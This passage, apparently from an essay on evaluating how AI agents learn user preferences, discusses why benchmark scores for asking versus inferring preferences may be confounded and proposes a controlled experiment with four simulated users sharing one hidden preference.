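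| Ratings | Which summaries the user liked | Which feature they liked | Finding a style that most users rate highly |

Hardly any agent would ask a parent about ampersands, and many people couldn't describe their own punctuation habits if asked. By contrast, a parent can state their child's age in a few words, but an agent may need many edited summaries to infer it. A low score for asking and a high score for learning from texts could therefore reflect which preference was tested as much as the agent's ability.

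The published scores can't answer this question because each benchmark has its own preferences, tasks and judges. A researcher could instead give the same hidden preference to four simulated users and have each reveal it in only one of these ways. The agent would then summarise the same new articles for all four, and the judge would score each component separately.
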